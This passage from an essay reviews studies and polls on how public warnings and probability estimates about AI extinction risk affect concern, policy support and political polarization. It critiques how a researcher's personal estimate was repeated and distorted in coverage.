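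*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched answers from before and after the event for 89 of the about 180 people who attended. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
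|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' answers changed the most. The fall among experts comes from two people and may not be meaningful. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even when they answer anonymously. Soares and Kestin also ran the study themselves. They acknowledge that the audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title, so the result is weak evidence about people who would have stayed at home.

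Respondents made this estimate assuming that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a listener could raise it and still be hopeful about regulation. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because nearly everyone already agreed, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The survey did not include questions about specific policies.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three larger randomised experiments on news headlines, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

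The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi measured these modest effects in the same survey that showed the headlines, so nobody knows how long they lasted. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The extinction headlines seemed to make people rate the impact of immediate harms lower in the second experiment, but not in the larger third experiment.

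The first two experiments also covered petitions and support for AI policies, but the article's main results concern beliefs and worries. Research on other subjects suggests that beliefs and worries are an unreliable guide to policy support. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans use an AI to help them write stories about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One experiment was about cuts to science funding and the other was about a cyberattack on satellites.

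| Effect compared with reading a story by an expert | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Support for policy | +0.16 | +0.54 |

The exercise made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it raised policy support more than three times as much for satellites as for AI. Compared with people who wrote about an unrelated topic, the effect on support for science funding was 0.10 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. Some of the difference in policy support between AI and satellites may come from the questions, since Ashkinaze and colleagues used two policy items in the first experiment and seven finer-grained ones in the second. They also expected satellites to be less politically divisive, so the exercise may raise policy support less for AI if its risks become a party issue.

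*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared letters from imagined future people with a factual climate report among 1,654 participants. It found no significant difference in support for climate policy or willingness to donate. The factual report may itself have persuaded people, so this result does not show that the letters had no effect.

People's actions can also differ from their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a persuasive AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by over 10 percentage points, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A campaigner who judged warnings only by how much they raised concern could therefore choose one that leads fewer people to act.

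None of these experiments isolates the effect of an expert's percentage. A researcher could test this fairly easily by showing one group Coxon's post with Hubinger's reply, and another group the same posts without the sentence that mentions 10%. Both groups would say whether they supported a specific bill, such as the rule on outside testing, once right after reading and again a month later. If 60% of people supported the bill without seeing the figure, the researcher would need about 4,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise of three percentage points.

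### The number as a public message

Harford thinks exchanging p(doom) estimates may be a poor way to start a serious discussion. People make forecasts for reasons other than improving decisions, such as making conversation, attracting attention or building a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. Similarly, a government could know the exact probability of an AI catastrophe and still prepare for the wrong kind.

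*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that a percentage gives a guess false authority, and calls the result "a hunch with a percent sign". A reader who sees 10% may assume that someone measured or calculated it, when only the speaker's reputation supports it. Shendruk goes too far in saying that combining such guesses achieves nothing, since pooling improved the persuasion tournament's shorter-range forecasts.

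Hubinger labeled his figure as a personal view, but people who repeated it were less careful. Scribner attributed the double-digit odds to "Anthropic researchers" in general, and Shendruk, like Chen, moved the deadline to 2030. Replacing the percentage with words would not have solved the problem, as Kennedy's reading of "a fair chance" showed. Hubinger could have kept the number and said what would change it, for example how much lower he would put the risk if companies waited until they had a plan. That would have been harder to fit into a headline but much more useful to Sanders's colleagues.

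Some critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. Shendruk points to a database of over 1,600 AI incidents, including fraud and sexual blackmail. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that this isn't true of individuals, who can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings don't settle whether such talk diverts funding or regulators' attention. A legislature has limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence could displace one on fraud even if voters cared about fraud as much as before.

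*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies to the related charge that warnings of extinction have driven investment in AI. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. It accepts that warnings could distract people if they concern only abstract future systems and play down present harms. Amodei's essay is hard to criticise on that ground because it starts from an attack that had already happened.

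The argument for raising the alarm anyway is that a legislature cannot choose between policies it never discusses. *Big bang, low bar* defends public attention to extreme AI risk against a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Its title summarises the sensible principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less evidence it needs to deserve discussion. Discussion takes few resources, like the asteroid network's first warning, so the threshold for it should be low. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), Joe Kwon, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, would similarly be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the pause never happened.

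The polls support this defence. In June 2026, most people who thought extinction likely did not treat it as a political priority, so a warning could usefully raise its priority even if it taught them nothing about the probability. A probability is a crude tool for this, but the aim is legitimate as long as nobody then uses the same figure to choose the policy.

Congress already had several proposals when the attention arrived. Scribner lists the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senators could not use Hubinger's figure to choose between them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

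Attention can also make agreement harder. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Much of that gap may have opened before Hubinger's post, so he shouldn't be blamed for it. But a bill that needs votes from both parties could lose more support from a wider split than it gains from a rise in average concern. The president's "hoax" remark gave his supporters a reason to become less concerned.
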